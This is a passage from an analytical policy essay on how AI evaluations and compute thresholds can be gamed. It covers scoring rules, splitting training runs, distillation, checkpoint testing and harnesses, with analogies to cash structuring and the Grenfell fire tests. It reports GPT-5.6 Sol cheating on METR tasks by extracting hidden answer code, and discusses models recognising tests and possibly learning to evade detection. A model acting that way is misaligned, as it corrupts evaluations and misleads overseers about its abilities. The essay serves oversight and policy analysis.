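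### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the correction can matter. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon is not how long the model can run without stopping. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

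METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to count such attempts.

How evaluators count cheating can change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It solves four properly, fails three and cheats on three. If the evaluators count the cheating attempts as failures, its success rate is 40% (4 out of 10). If they discard them, it is 57% (4 out of 7). If they count them as successes, it is 70% (7 out of 10). The same behaviour therefore gives a time horizon below 40 hours under the first rule and above 40 hours under the other two.

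METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol follow the same pattern. The last column compares them with a hypothetical safety threshold at 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Estimate against a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Above |

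Under this threshold, the scoring rule would determine whether the developer had to add safeguards. The model's behaviour caused the difficulty, but the people who wrote the rule would decide the outcome, just as they would by choosing which tasks fall within the test's scope.

The threshold could also apply to the upper end of the interval instead of the central estimate, in which case even the strictest scoring would put the model right at 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks and so made the interval for that method very wide.

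METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure comes from its standard method, which counts cheating as failure. METR also looked at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

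The right scoring rule depends on the danger being tested for. For a threshold on long software projects, counting a stolen answer as a success credits the model with work it did not do. But breaking into the test software is evidence of the relevant skill when the threshold concerns cyberattacks, and scoring it as a plain failure discards that evidence. An evaluator can limit its own discretion by fixing the rule before the test and publishing the score under the alternatives, as METR did.

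### When both gaps are present

A narrow test can make a behaviour gap easier to produce. Volkswagen's engineers could make cars recognise the American emissions test because it followed a fixed, published pattern. Limited access to an AI model makes such a gap harder to find. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model, and researchers often share a single connection that limits how much they can use it. This leaves them less time to run varied tests and to check the results for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

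The two gaps can also add up. Suppose a model would score 65 in ordinary use and must stay below a threshold of 50 to pass. Leaving out a tool lowers its test score by 10 points, and the model recognising that it is being tested lowers it by another 10, so it scores 45 and passes. With only one of the gaps, it would have scored 55 and failed.

Closing either gap would have triggered the extra safeguards, even though the developer could seem to excuse each one by pointing to the other. It could truthfully say that the missing tool would not have changed the outcome if the model had behaved normally, and that the model's behaviour would not have mattered if the testers had included the tool.

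A developer is partly responsible for how its model behaves because it trained the model, even though often nobody wrote the behaviour into it. AISI's results suggest that training choices strongly affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators also have some influence, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can change the rate. If the developer allowed two days of testing without tools, the test was narrow however the model behaved.

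Blaming the test can also hide the real cause of a gap, as Volkswagen's false explanations did for almost a year. Testers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. They can add the missing tool while leaving the signs of a test in place, then remove those signs while keeping the tools and tasks the same. If they change both at once and the score rises, they know that the first score was too low but not why.

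Even a clean test result can be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If tests found much less misbehaviour in a future model, the model might be better trained, or it might have learned to evade detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release isn't enough to determine which, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

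## Splitting the training run, the model or the company

Even good tests don't help if the rules don't require a model to be tested. When a threshold is based on a quantity, such as training operations or revenue, a developer can stay below it by splitting up whatever is measured. Banks and their regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades.

### Cash deposits below $10,000

In the United States, a bank must file a report with the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Someone with $27,000 could try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days, a practice lawyers call structuring.

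American law deals with split cash deposits in two ways. A bank that knows of several cash deposits by one person on the same day must add them up, so three deposits of $9,000 at three branches count as $27,000. This rule doesn't catch deposits made days apart, so a federal statute, section 5324 of title 31, also makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the person earned the money honestly.

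Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because those are the day's takings commits no offence. In 1994 the Supreme Court held in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors also had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

### Dividing an online platform

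The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. One of its thresholds is 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company whose messaging service has 60 million users there might relaunch it as two apps with 30 million users each and still let users of one app message users of the other.

Article 13 of the Act (European Union, 2022) forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to get around the thresholds. The ban covers contractual, commercial, technical and any other methods. Like the American cash law, it depends on purpose. But under Article 13, splitting also does not stop the European Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper. If the Commission suspects a split, it can demand any information it needs to find out.

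The power to designate a company as a gatekeeper even if it splits its service probably matters more than the ban on splitting. A depositor who successfully splits cash prevents the report, and the state can only punish the act afterwards, but a platform company that splits its service can still be given all the duties of a gatekeeper, so splitting can at most delay them.

The AI Act has no equivalent ban on splitting a training run. Its nearest counterpart is the Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of such a model takes on the extra duties only when it learns of the designation. If a provider crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, its duties start at the moment of crossing and the Commission can fine it.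 A low official count therefore postpones the duties until designation.

### Three runs under one line

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 1.2 × 10^25 operations and plans to split the training into three runs of 4 × 10^24 operations each. The first run starts from random weights, and each later run starts from the weights saved by the one before it.

4 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25

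Each of the three runs uses 40% of the EU's compute threshold, so together they put the finished model 20% above it. Training is a long series of small adjustments to the weights, so pausing it twice makes almost no difference to the result. Developers already save and resume runs for other reasons, such as a hardware failure.

Adding the runs together makes sense only because they are linked. If the developer had trained three separate models from random weights, none would have used more than 4 × 10^24 operations. A rule that added up everything a company trains would treat a maker of many small models like the maker of one large one. So a rule has to specify what passes from one run to the next, such as weights or training data that an earlier model wrote.

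The European Commission defines a model broadly enough to count the three linked runs as one model. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that gives it general abilities, and includes everything the developer, or someone acting on its behalf, does to the model afterwards. The three runs therefore total 1.2 × 10^25, and the model crosses the threshold halfway through the third.

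The developer must estimate the cumulative total before the large run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed the threshold. If its first estimate is below the threshold, it must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

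The Commission allows estimates to be up to 30% out, in the developer's best judgement, because exact figures are hard to obtain, especially before training ends. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions. The margin does not entitle a developer to pick the lowest figure it can defend, although an outsider would have trouble telling whether it had done so.

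### How the rules add up computing and revenue

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Three linked runs of 4 × 10^25 operations each would therefore total 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold.

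| Situation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains its own model further | Add the later training to the same model | Add the later training |
| Another company trains the model further | That company becomes responsible if it uses more than a third of the original computing | Covers that company only if its own computing for the model exceeds 10^26 |
| The developer merges existing models | Add the training behind each model's weights | No specific rule |
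| A large model helps to train a small one | Leave out the large model's training | No specific rule |
| Users spend more computing on each answer | Leave it out | Leaves it out |
| The developer belongs to a group of companies | No revenue line for this classification | Adds the revenue of affiliates |

New York modelled its amended RAISE Act on the Californian law, so it probably treats later training and affiliates in the same way. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by also counting a small model as a frontier model if it was trained with the help of a large model above the threshold and its own computing cost more than $5 million. The later amendments rewrote the definitions around that clause, so it may not have survived.

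Splitting a company is unlikely to get it below California's $500 million revenue threshold, because the law combines the revenue of companies under common control. If a developer with $600 million in revenue moved half its business into a sister company with the same parent, each would have $300 million, but their combined revenue would still exceed the threshold.

The revenue test does not count the revenue of an independent partner that sells the developer's model to its own customers. It also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales is below the revenue threshold without splitting anything, however large its models are. It still has the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

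### Further training and the 15% proposal

Even a rule that adds up every operation correctly can miss a capable model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that let a developer get more capability from less counted computing: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train another, enlarging a trained model, and using more computing when the model answers. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, which address some of these gaps.

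The concern about fine-tuning applied mainly to American rules. A 2023 executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have counted fine-tuning only for models that were already above the threshold. A developer could have trained a model to just below 10^26 operations, then continued training it and called the rest fine-tuning.

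Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the computing used in the original training, in one go or in total, because most fine-tuning is small and harmless. It typically uses less than 1% of the original computing, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

The figure comes from a formula for how a model's prediction error falls with more training compute. Results vary by about 1%, so they took a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliably detectable improvement. The error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so a 2% fall needs 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the compute. They rounded up this 14.4% increase.

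This proposal's weakness is that the formula describes ordinary training, while some later training is much more effective. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and also spent more computing on each answer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training computing, too little to trigger a 15% rule, although it is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

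Counting all training compute, as the EU does, does not fully solve the problem either. A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 8 × 10^23 of reasoning training totals 9.8 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold. The sum counts every operation equally, although the reasoning training may add more ability than a much larger amount of ordinary training would.

### Large models that teach small ones

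In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos group it with two other methods of reuse from reinforcement learning, and estimate that a developer may need up to ten times less computing than to train the model from scratch. The savings vary. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing, while the makers of another model reported using 50 times less than its teacher.

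Distillation uses computing to train the teacher model, run it to produce outputs, and train the student model on those outputs. Suppose these steps take 3 × 10^25, 1 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 operations, respectively. The European Commission's counting rules exclude the teacher's training but include the computing that produces artificial training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If the student learns from private data, it therefore counts as a model of 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, even though the three steps together take seven times as many.

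The teacher would have its own duties if the developer offered it in the EU. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned explains that a developer might avoid these duties by keeping the teacher out of the European market and selling only the student there. He doubts this would always work, because the AI Act also lets officials judge capabilities by benchmarks and other tools.

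The guidelines are also less clear about distillation than the counting rules suggest. The Commission mentions it as one way in which a provider may develop "a model", and treats a provider's later work on its model as part of the same model. On that reading, a student model distilled from a developer's own teacher model might count as part of the teacher, and so be above the 10^25 line from the start. Technology's Legal Edge takes a similar view of the much lower line of 10^23 operations, the Commission's main sign that a model is general-purpose, and says a small variant keeps that status if the original had it. For the 10^25 line, the counting rules and the passage on later work support different readings, and a developer could cite whichever suits it.

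Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for all distilled models. Covering the students of large teachers is the better remedy, because a student gets its ability from its teacher. A tenfold lower threshold would also cover a student that learned from a weak teacher and saved very little compute.

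The exception for public data leaves a smaller gap. According to Epoch AI, generating artificial data for the model phi-4 took about a quarter as much computing as its pre-training, an unusually high share. At that ratio, a developer might use 8.4 × 10^24 operations for training and 2.1 × 10^24 for data, a total of 1.05 × 10^25. If it published the data before training, the wording of the guidelines would let it report only 8.4 × 10^24. The Commission made the exception because no one may be able to tell such data from other public text. Publishing the data would give it to competitors, which should discourage most developers from using the exception this way.

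### Enlarging a model and spending more on each answer

Model expansion means adding untrained parts to a trained model and then training the larger version. Because part of the larger model is already trained, it learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76%, depending on the method.

The European Commission includes the computing used to produce any existing weights in a new model's total, so a developer cannot count the small version and its enlargement separately. But no rule can count the operations that expansion saves, because the developer never performs them. If a model would need 1.6 × 10^25 operations from scratch and expansion halves this, the developer uses only 8 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU's threshold for such models to 5 × 10^24, or even 2 × 10^24. They concede that their estimates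 of the savings come from experiments designed for other purposes. A separate threshold for each technique would also need revising whenever someone found a better technique.

Their last gap is computing at run time. A model can produce many answers and select the best, which takes more computing per request but no further training. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing per request can have the same effect as about 100 times the training. A model trained with 10^24 operations usually uses around 10^11 per request, and raising that to 10^14 would give it roughly the ability of a model trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, extra computing per request can replace even more training.

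They recommend adding the equivalent amount to the training total. This would be awkward to apply, since the customer may decide how much computing to use, months after release. They also note that heavy use at run time makes every answer expensive, which makes it poorly suited to a mass-market product. An attacker who needs only a few very good answers might accept the cost. A capability test with the same heavy use would measure the effect directly, without converting it into hypothetical training operations.

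### Several companies, one model

The EU's rule for outside companies leaves another gap. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission chose this fraction because it expects that much extra training to change a model significantly, but it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it.

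Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and publishes the figure, and company B then trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Neither company has the duties, because A's own model is still at 9 × 10^24 and B used only 22% of A's total, which is too little to make it the provider under the rule of thumb.

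This changes if B is working for A, because the guidelines add work that others do on the developer's behalf. It also changes if B cannot find out or estimate A's figure, because B must then use a much lower fixed limit, which 2 × 10^24 operations would exceed. The gap is therefore widest for models whose training is well documented. The Commission assesses cases individually and could still designate the resulting model.

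Several models can also work together without merging their weights. Harned describes a system of six openly available models that could use one another's answers. The system scored higher than GPT-4o on an automated test of chat quality. The rule on merged weights does not obviously cover such a system, because the six models remain separate and adding up their training compute would exaggerate what the combination can do.

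### Detecting compute structuring

All these rules depend on the developer reporting which runs are linked. A dishonest developer could rent computers from cloud companies under several accounts and report nothing. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) ask whether those companies could detect this. Compute structuring means splitting or modifying computing workloads to avoid regulation. Seferis and Fist describe possible methods, but neither they nor Pistillo and Villalobos accuse any developer of using them.

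A developer could run the parts of a training run one after another, as in the example of the three runs, perhaps with a different cloud company each time. It could also run them side by side, with each account training a copy of the model on part of the data and exchanging updates with the others. Or it could disguise training as another workload, such as a weather simulation or a service that answers users' questions.

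The method of detection relies on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- They can record the hardware, duration, speed and data traffic of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
- They check who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with each other or with a central authority.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a later one would be out of date.

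Sharing reports is the least secure of these. It happens only partly today, and Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. Without shared reports, a developer could give one run to each cloud company and none of them would see the total.

The first step is to sort jobs by total number of operations, throughput (operations per second) and the bandwidth between machines (how fast they exchange data). A job above the limits on all three, or one that the customer declares as training, counts as training. A job above one or two limits counts as "potentially training", and a job below all three counts as neither. The limit for total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because the parts of a split run are small. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

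Disguising a training job does not help much against these measurements. A developer can add fake internet traffic, but the job still has to perform all the operations of training at the same speed.

In the second step, the cloud company or authority looks at each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It adds up the jobs that follow one another, then those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and finally combines the two groups. If the total operations or the throughput exceeds the limit, someone inspects the customer.

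Much of the system's ability to detect split training runs comes from its throughput limit. Seferis and Fist set it so low that a developer who stayed under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, a three-year minimum gives a limit of about 10^17 operations per second. If each of the three runs of 4 × 10^24 operations takes 40 days, it averages about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second, more than ten times the limit. The system would therefore flag the first run before there was another run to add to it.

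A limit this low would also flag many innocent customers. About 260 chips would reach it if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the earlier example of training compute. A start-up or a university can rent that many. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that only a few companies can afford frontier training. Their reasoning is more convincing at the American threshold of 10^26 operations, where the limit would be about 2,600 chips.

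They argue that parallel jobs can be detected from their data traffic. Copies of a model that train together normally exchange updates after every step, and each update is about as large as the model. With a one-terabyte model, each copy would exchange around 100,000 terabytes over 100,000 steps. Researchers have reduced such traffic by a factor of about 500, but that would still leave 200 terabytes moving at regular intervals between supposedly unrelated customers. The experiments behind this reduction used only four groups of eight chips and models of up to a billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

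Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if a model could be trained with almost no communication. A developer might do this by training specialised parts of the model separately and combining them at the end, which one research team reports doing on a small scale. If this worked for frontier models and each part could be small, there would be no large jobs or heavy traffic to detect.

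The method is also applied to each customer separately, so three companies with a secret common owner would look unrelated unless the identity checks revealed the connection. Checks for cash structuring have the same weakness when someone recruits friends to make the deposits.

Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible, but they did not test their algorithms on a cloud company's records, so nobody knows how many split runs the method would miss or how many ordinary customers it would flag. They note that the existing public records of cloud jobs do not resemble frontier training, which makes even a test on old data difficult.

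Their proposal is designed for cloud customers and is less useful for developers that own their data centres. The measurements would be just as informative there, and an authority could add up the jobs in the same way. But the developer would be reporting on itself, with no separate cloud company to report on it, so the authority would need inspectors, or chips that produce records the owner cannot alter. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building such verification into chips and servers would take two to four years.

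### Efficient models below the line

The case for finding hidden computing operations depends on the number of operations being a good guide to danger. Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argue in a joint post that it is becoming a worse guide. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training computing. Developers now also rely on distillation, artificial data, reasoning training, and separate models that score answers during training. Tools such as web search and programming software add ability after training.

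A model below the threshold may therefore be as capable as one above it, even if its developer has evaded nothing. Suppose a better training method lets one developer train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations when its competitors would have needed 1.5 × 10^25. Another developer plans a single run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations and divides it between two companies that pretend to be independent. Only the second developer has partitioned a training run, though the two models may be equally dangerous.

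Distillation is harder to classify, because small models are faster and cheaper to run and developers have good reason to make them even without a threshold. Meta, for instance, used a larger model called Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models. Evidence is useful if it shows whether the developer would have made the same choice without the threshold. An internal plan to move the last third of a run to another company for no engineering reason would be strong evidence of partitioning. A training total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP would not be, although many models bunched just below the threshold would deserve a closer look.

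The EU's threshold is also becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

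Epoch AI still considers the training compute count useful, alongside capability tests, for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations would leave officials with fewer models to examine. But developers could also use ten times as much compute before they had any reason to split a training run, and efficient models would fall further below the threshold. The Commission would then depend more on its power to designate models below the threshold, which requires evidence of their capabilities.

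## Choosing which version is tested, how hard and when

Evidence of what a model can do comes mostly from tests. Whoever runs a test chooses which version of the model to test, with what settings, how hard and when, and any of these choices can move a score across a threshold. Similar choices in British fire tests on building materials are well documented because a public inquiry obtained the manufacturers' internal emails.

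### Fire tests before Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread mainly through plastic-cored aluminium panels on the outside walls, and the combustible foam insulation behind them contributed. Official guidance gave builders two main ways to insulate a building taller than 18 metres. They could use insulation of "limited combustibility", which ruled out these foams, or a complete wall system that had passed a large fire test. A laboratory sets fire to a wall, and the temperature at its upper sensors must not exceed 600°C within a set time. A pass applies only to the exact combination of materials tested.

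The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines how three manufacturers handled their fire tests. Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower, failed its first test in February 2014, when flames rose over the top of the test wall after 26 minutes. It passed a second test in May with a wall that had cladding panels 12 millimetres thick instead of 8 and narrower gaps between them. Celotex had also placed 6-millimetre boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, at the upper temperature sensors and at the top of the wall. It covered these boards with thinner cladding panels, so the surface stayed nearly level.

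The laboratory's written description of the wall and Celotex's marketing both left out the boards. Celotex asked the laboratory to remove a photograph that showed them. The photograph stayed in the full report, but Celotex gave customers an abridged version without photographs. The Inquiry concluded that the laboratory technician in charge had known about the boards, but he denied this. Celotex says its own review after the fire found differences between the wall and its description. It also says that its current management had not known of these problems and that it disclosed the relevant findings as soon as they were available.

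The tower had only small quantities of Kingspan's insulation, K15. A wall containing K15 passed the test in May 2005. From 2006 Kingspan sold a different version, with a new blowing agent (the chemical that makes the foam expand) and small holes in its foil facing. Four walls with the new version failed in 2007 and 2008, and a Kingspan employee described the first of these tests as a "raging inferno". Kingspan kept citing the 2005 pass without telling customers that it no longer made the version tested, and withdrew the test reports only in October 2020.

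In March 2014 Kingspan tested a wall with a trial version of K15 that it was not selling. That wall failed as well, yet as late as February 2015 the company cited the test as evidence that K15 was suitable for tall buildings.

Arconic made the aluminium panels on Grenfell Tower, which were folded into trays called cassettes and hung on rails. Builders could also rivet the panels flat to a frame. A French laboratory tested both forms in December 2004. The riveted panels got a European Class B rating, but the laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat. Arconic sent the riveted result to the British certification body and withheld the cassette result. It told customers that the panels were Class B whichever way they were fixed.

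Even the riveted result was doubtful. The test had a 50-millimetre air gap behind the panels, although 20 millimetres was more realistic, and riveted panels reached only Class C in 2013. Claude Wehrle, who handled the certification at Arconic, said that staff had regarded the failed cassette test as a rogue result, because cassettes have fewer exposed edges and should burn less. The Inquiry rejected this explanation. If Arconic had believed the result was a rogue one, it could have checked with a second test, but it did not run one until 2011, and the laboratory had to stop that test early too.

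The Inquiry found that all three companies had deliberately misled the market. There has been no comparable finding about AI evaluations, but AI developers face the same choices. A developer would be acting as Celotex did if it tested a model with an extra safeguard that customers would never get. It would be acting as Kingspan did if it retrained a model but still cited the earlier tests, and as Arconic did if it tested two configurations and presented the safer result as true of both.

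### Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

A change that looks small to an engineer can have a large effect on the property that a test measures. In small-scale tests reported in 2008, Kingspan's new foam caught fire sooner than the old foam and gave off twice as much heat. Kingspan's technical director told the Inquiry that he had not expected the new foam to burn very differently, because its chemistry was so similar and the holes in the foil took up less than 0.5% of the surface. But the foil's manufacturer had warned Kingspan in 2005 that the holes would let gases escape and burn.

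AI developers face this problem because they often keep training a model while others test it. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) covers o1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI ran its ordinary safety evaluations on the version it released on 5 December, but ran the tests for its capability thresholds on an earlier "near-final" checkpoint, which outside experts also attacked. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because, it said, the base model had stayed the same and later training had only made o1 better at following instructions and producing the right format. The American and British AI safety institutes also tested "a version" of o1, but OpenAI did not include their results.

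In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi objected that the tested model was substantially worse than the released one. He quoted Roon, an OpenAI employee, who agreed that the earlier checkpoint followed instructions less well. Roon attributed this to progress so fast that the company had to write more system cards. He added that the threshold tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, more than to show off what it could do.

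That last point counts against using the weaker checkpoint, because an understated score in a safety test can lead to a safeguard being removed, whereas understating a model's ability in an advertisement harms only the company.

Better instruction-following can also raise a score without adding knowledge. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a threshold of 50, and a model can answer 60 of them correctly. The checkpoint gives a fifth of those answers in a format the scoring program cannot read, so it scores 48. The release gets the format right 98% of the time and scores about 59. The second score triggers the duty, even though the model gained no knowledge of biology or chemistry between the tests.

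Nobody has shown that this happened with o1, or that OpenAI chose the checkpoint for its lower score. Unlike Kingspan, which kept its change of product quiet, OpenAI stated which tests it had run on which checkpoint, so readers of the card could raise the objection themselves. OpenAI relied less on an earlier version for its next reasoning model, o3-mini, in January 2025. According to the *o3-mini system card*, the attacks by experts and two studies of persuasion used a near-final checkpoint, and all other tests used the final model.

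The criticism returned in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee told the newspaper that testing checkpoints was bad practice. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, the company trains a model further on a dangerous subject, such as biology, to find out what someone determined to misuse it could get from it. The o3-mini safety report included such a result for the older GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

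OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that no standard required the extra training, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

A developer can check with little effort whether the checkpoint and the release are "nearly identical" by running a sample of the same tests on both. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the release scores 4 points higher than the checkpoint on the sample. The earlier result is good enough if the checkpoint scored 20 on the full test, but if it scored 47, the developer needs to repeat the full test on the release. A result for an older model is much harder to apply to a new one, because the differences are larger and the new model may have abilities that the old one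 lacked.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a voluntary format for reporting AI tests. Developers using it state whether the results came from a version other than the released one, whether they tested earlier versions without reporting it, and what caveats apply when they use such results in public claims. Kingspan would have found these questions very awkward to answer about K15, but OpenAI could have answered them easily about o1 because it had already published most of the answers.

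### Results with and without safeguards

Kingspan also got a good fire rating for K15 by testing only the foil from the front of the board, attached to a backing that doesn't burn. It then claimed the result for the whole board, including the foam. Kingspan told the Inquiry that this was legitimate because the guidance referred to the "surface" of a product. The Inquiry called that reading artificial, and noted that a fire consultant had advised the company to test the complete product before making any claim.

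A developer does something similar if it reports only how well a chatbot's safeguards work. It might show that a filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests but not test what the model can do without it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report both.

Results without mitigations show how much harm a model could do if its safeguards fail. Users may find prompts that get around a filter, further training may remove the model's refusals, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the company's filters. Results with mitigations show whether the safeguards work against people who try to get past them. If a developer reports only results with mitigations, its model could still be very dangerous, behind a filter that nobody has broken yet. Reporting only results without mitigations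 may show that the current model is harmless, but it provides no evidence that the safeguards will be good enough for a more capable one.

Bowen and colleagues compared companies' reports and found that most included results with safeguards or without them, but not both. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and did not report results with safeguards. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only results with safeguards.

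They also tested four models themselves. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions too harmless to set off the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. All four models are now old, so the results are only of historical interest. The thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary and meant only to illustrate the method.

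| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests | Over the illustrative thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Both |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Knowledge only |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Neither |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Neither |

With safeguards on, o1 looked about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The difference in knowledge between the two models would matter if someone stole the weights or found a way around the refusals. o1's knowledge was as dangerous as GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests much more often. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 seemed safe to offer through OpenAI's servers as long as the company kept the weights secure.

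As outsiders, they had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. This is a weakness in their method, because a model may know textbook chemistry and still fail to plan a weapon, or the reverse. The weakness supports their own argument, and it is why they want government institutes to have access to the unprotected models.

Publishing both results also makes it harder to use a mitigation to get under a threshold. If outsiders see only that a model scores 30 with its filter, they may think the model is weak. If they also see that it scores 60 without the filter, they can ask whether every customer has the filter. However, detailed scores can help an attacker choose which model to attack. Bowen and colleagues want companies to disclose, at a minimum, whether a model exceeds thresholds that the companies set beforehand. They also suggest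 that companies consider publishing the raw scores for greater transparency.

### The software around the model

A test also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, passes on its actions and manages what it can remember. Changing the harness can change the score a great deal, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another on the same day in September 2026.

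The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so the foundation uses that score to compare them. The other harness let the model use features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the material it can take into account at any one time. Nobody was evading anything, since ARC-AGI-3 measures general ability rather than danger and the foundation published both scores.

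If a safety threshold on a similar test were 80%, however, the choice of harness would decide whether the duty applied. Using the same harness for every model is fairer for ranking them, because no company gets special help. For a safety threshold, the developer should use the best harness that customers or attackers could plausibly have, because the threshold concerns what people can do with the model. If OpenAI's customers can use the same context features, a test without them measures a weaker product than the one OpenAI sells.

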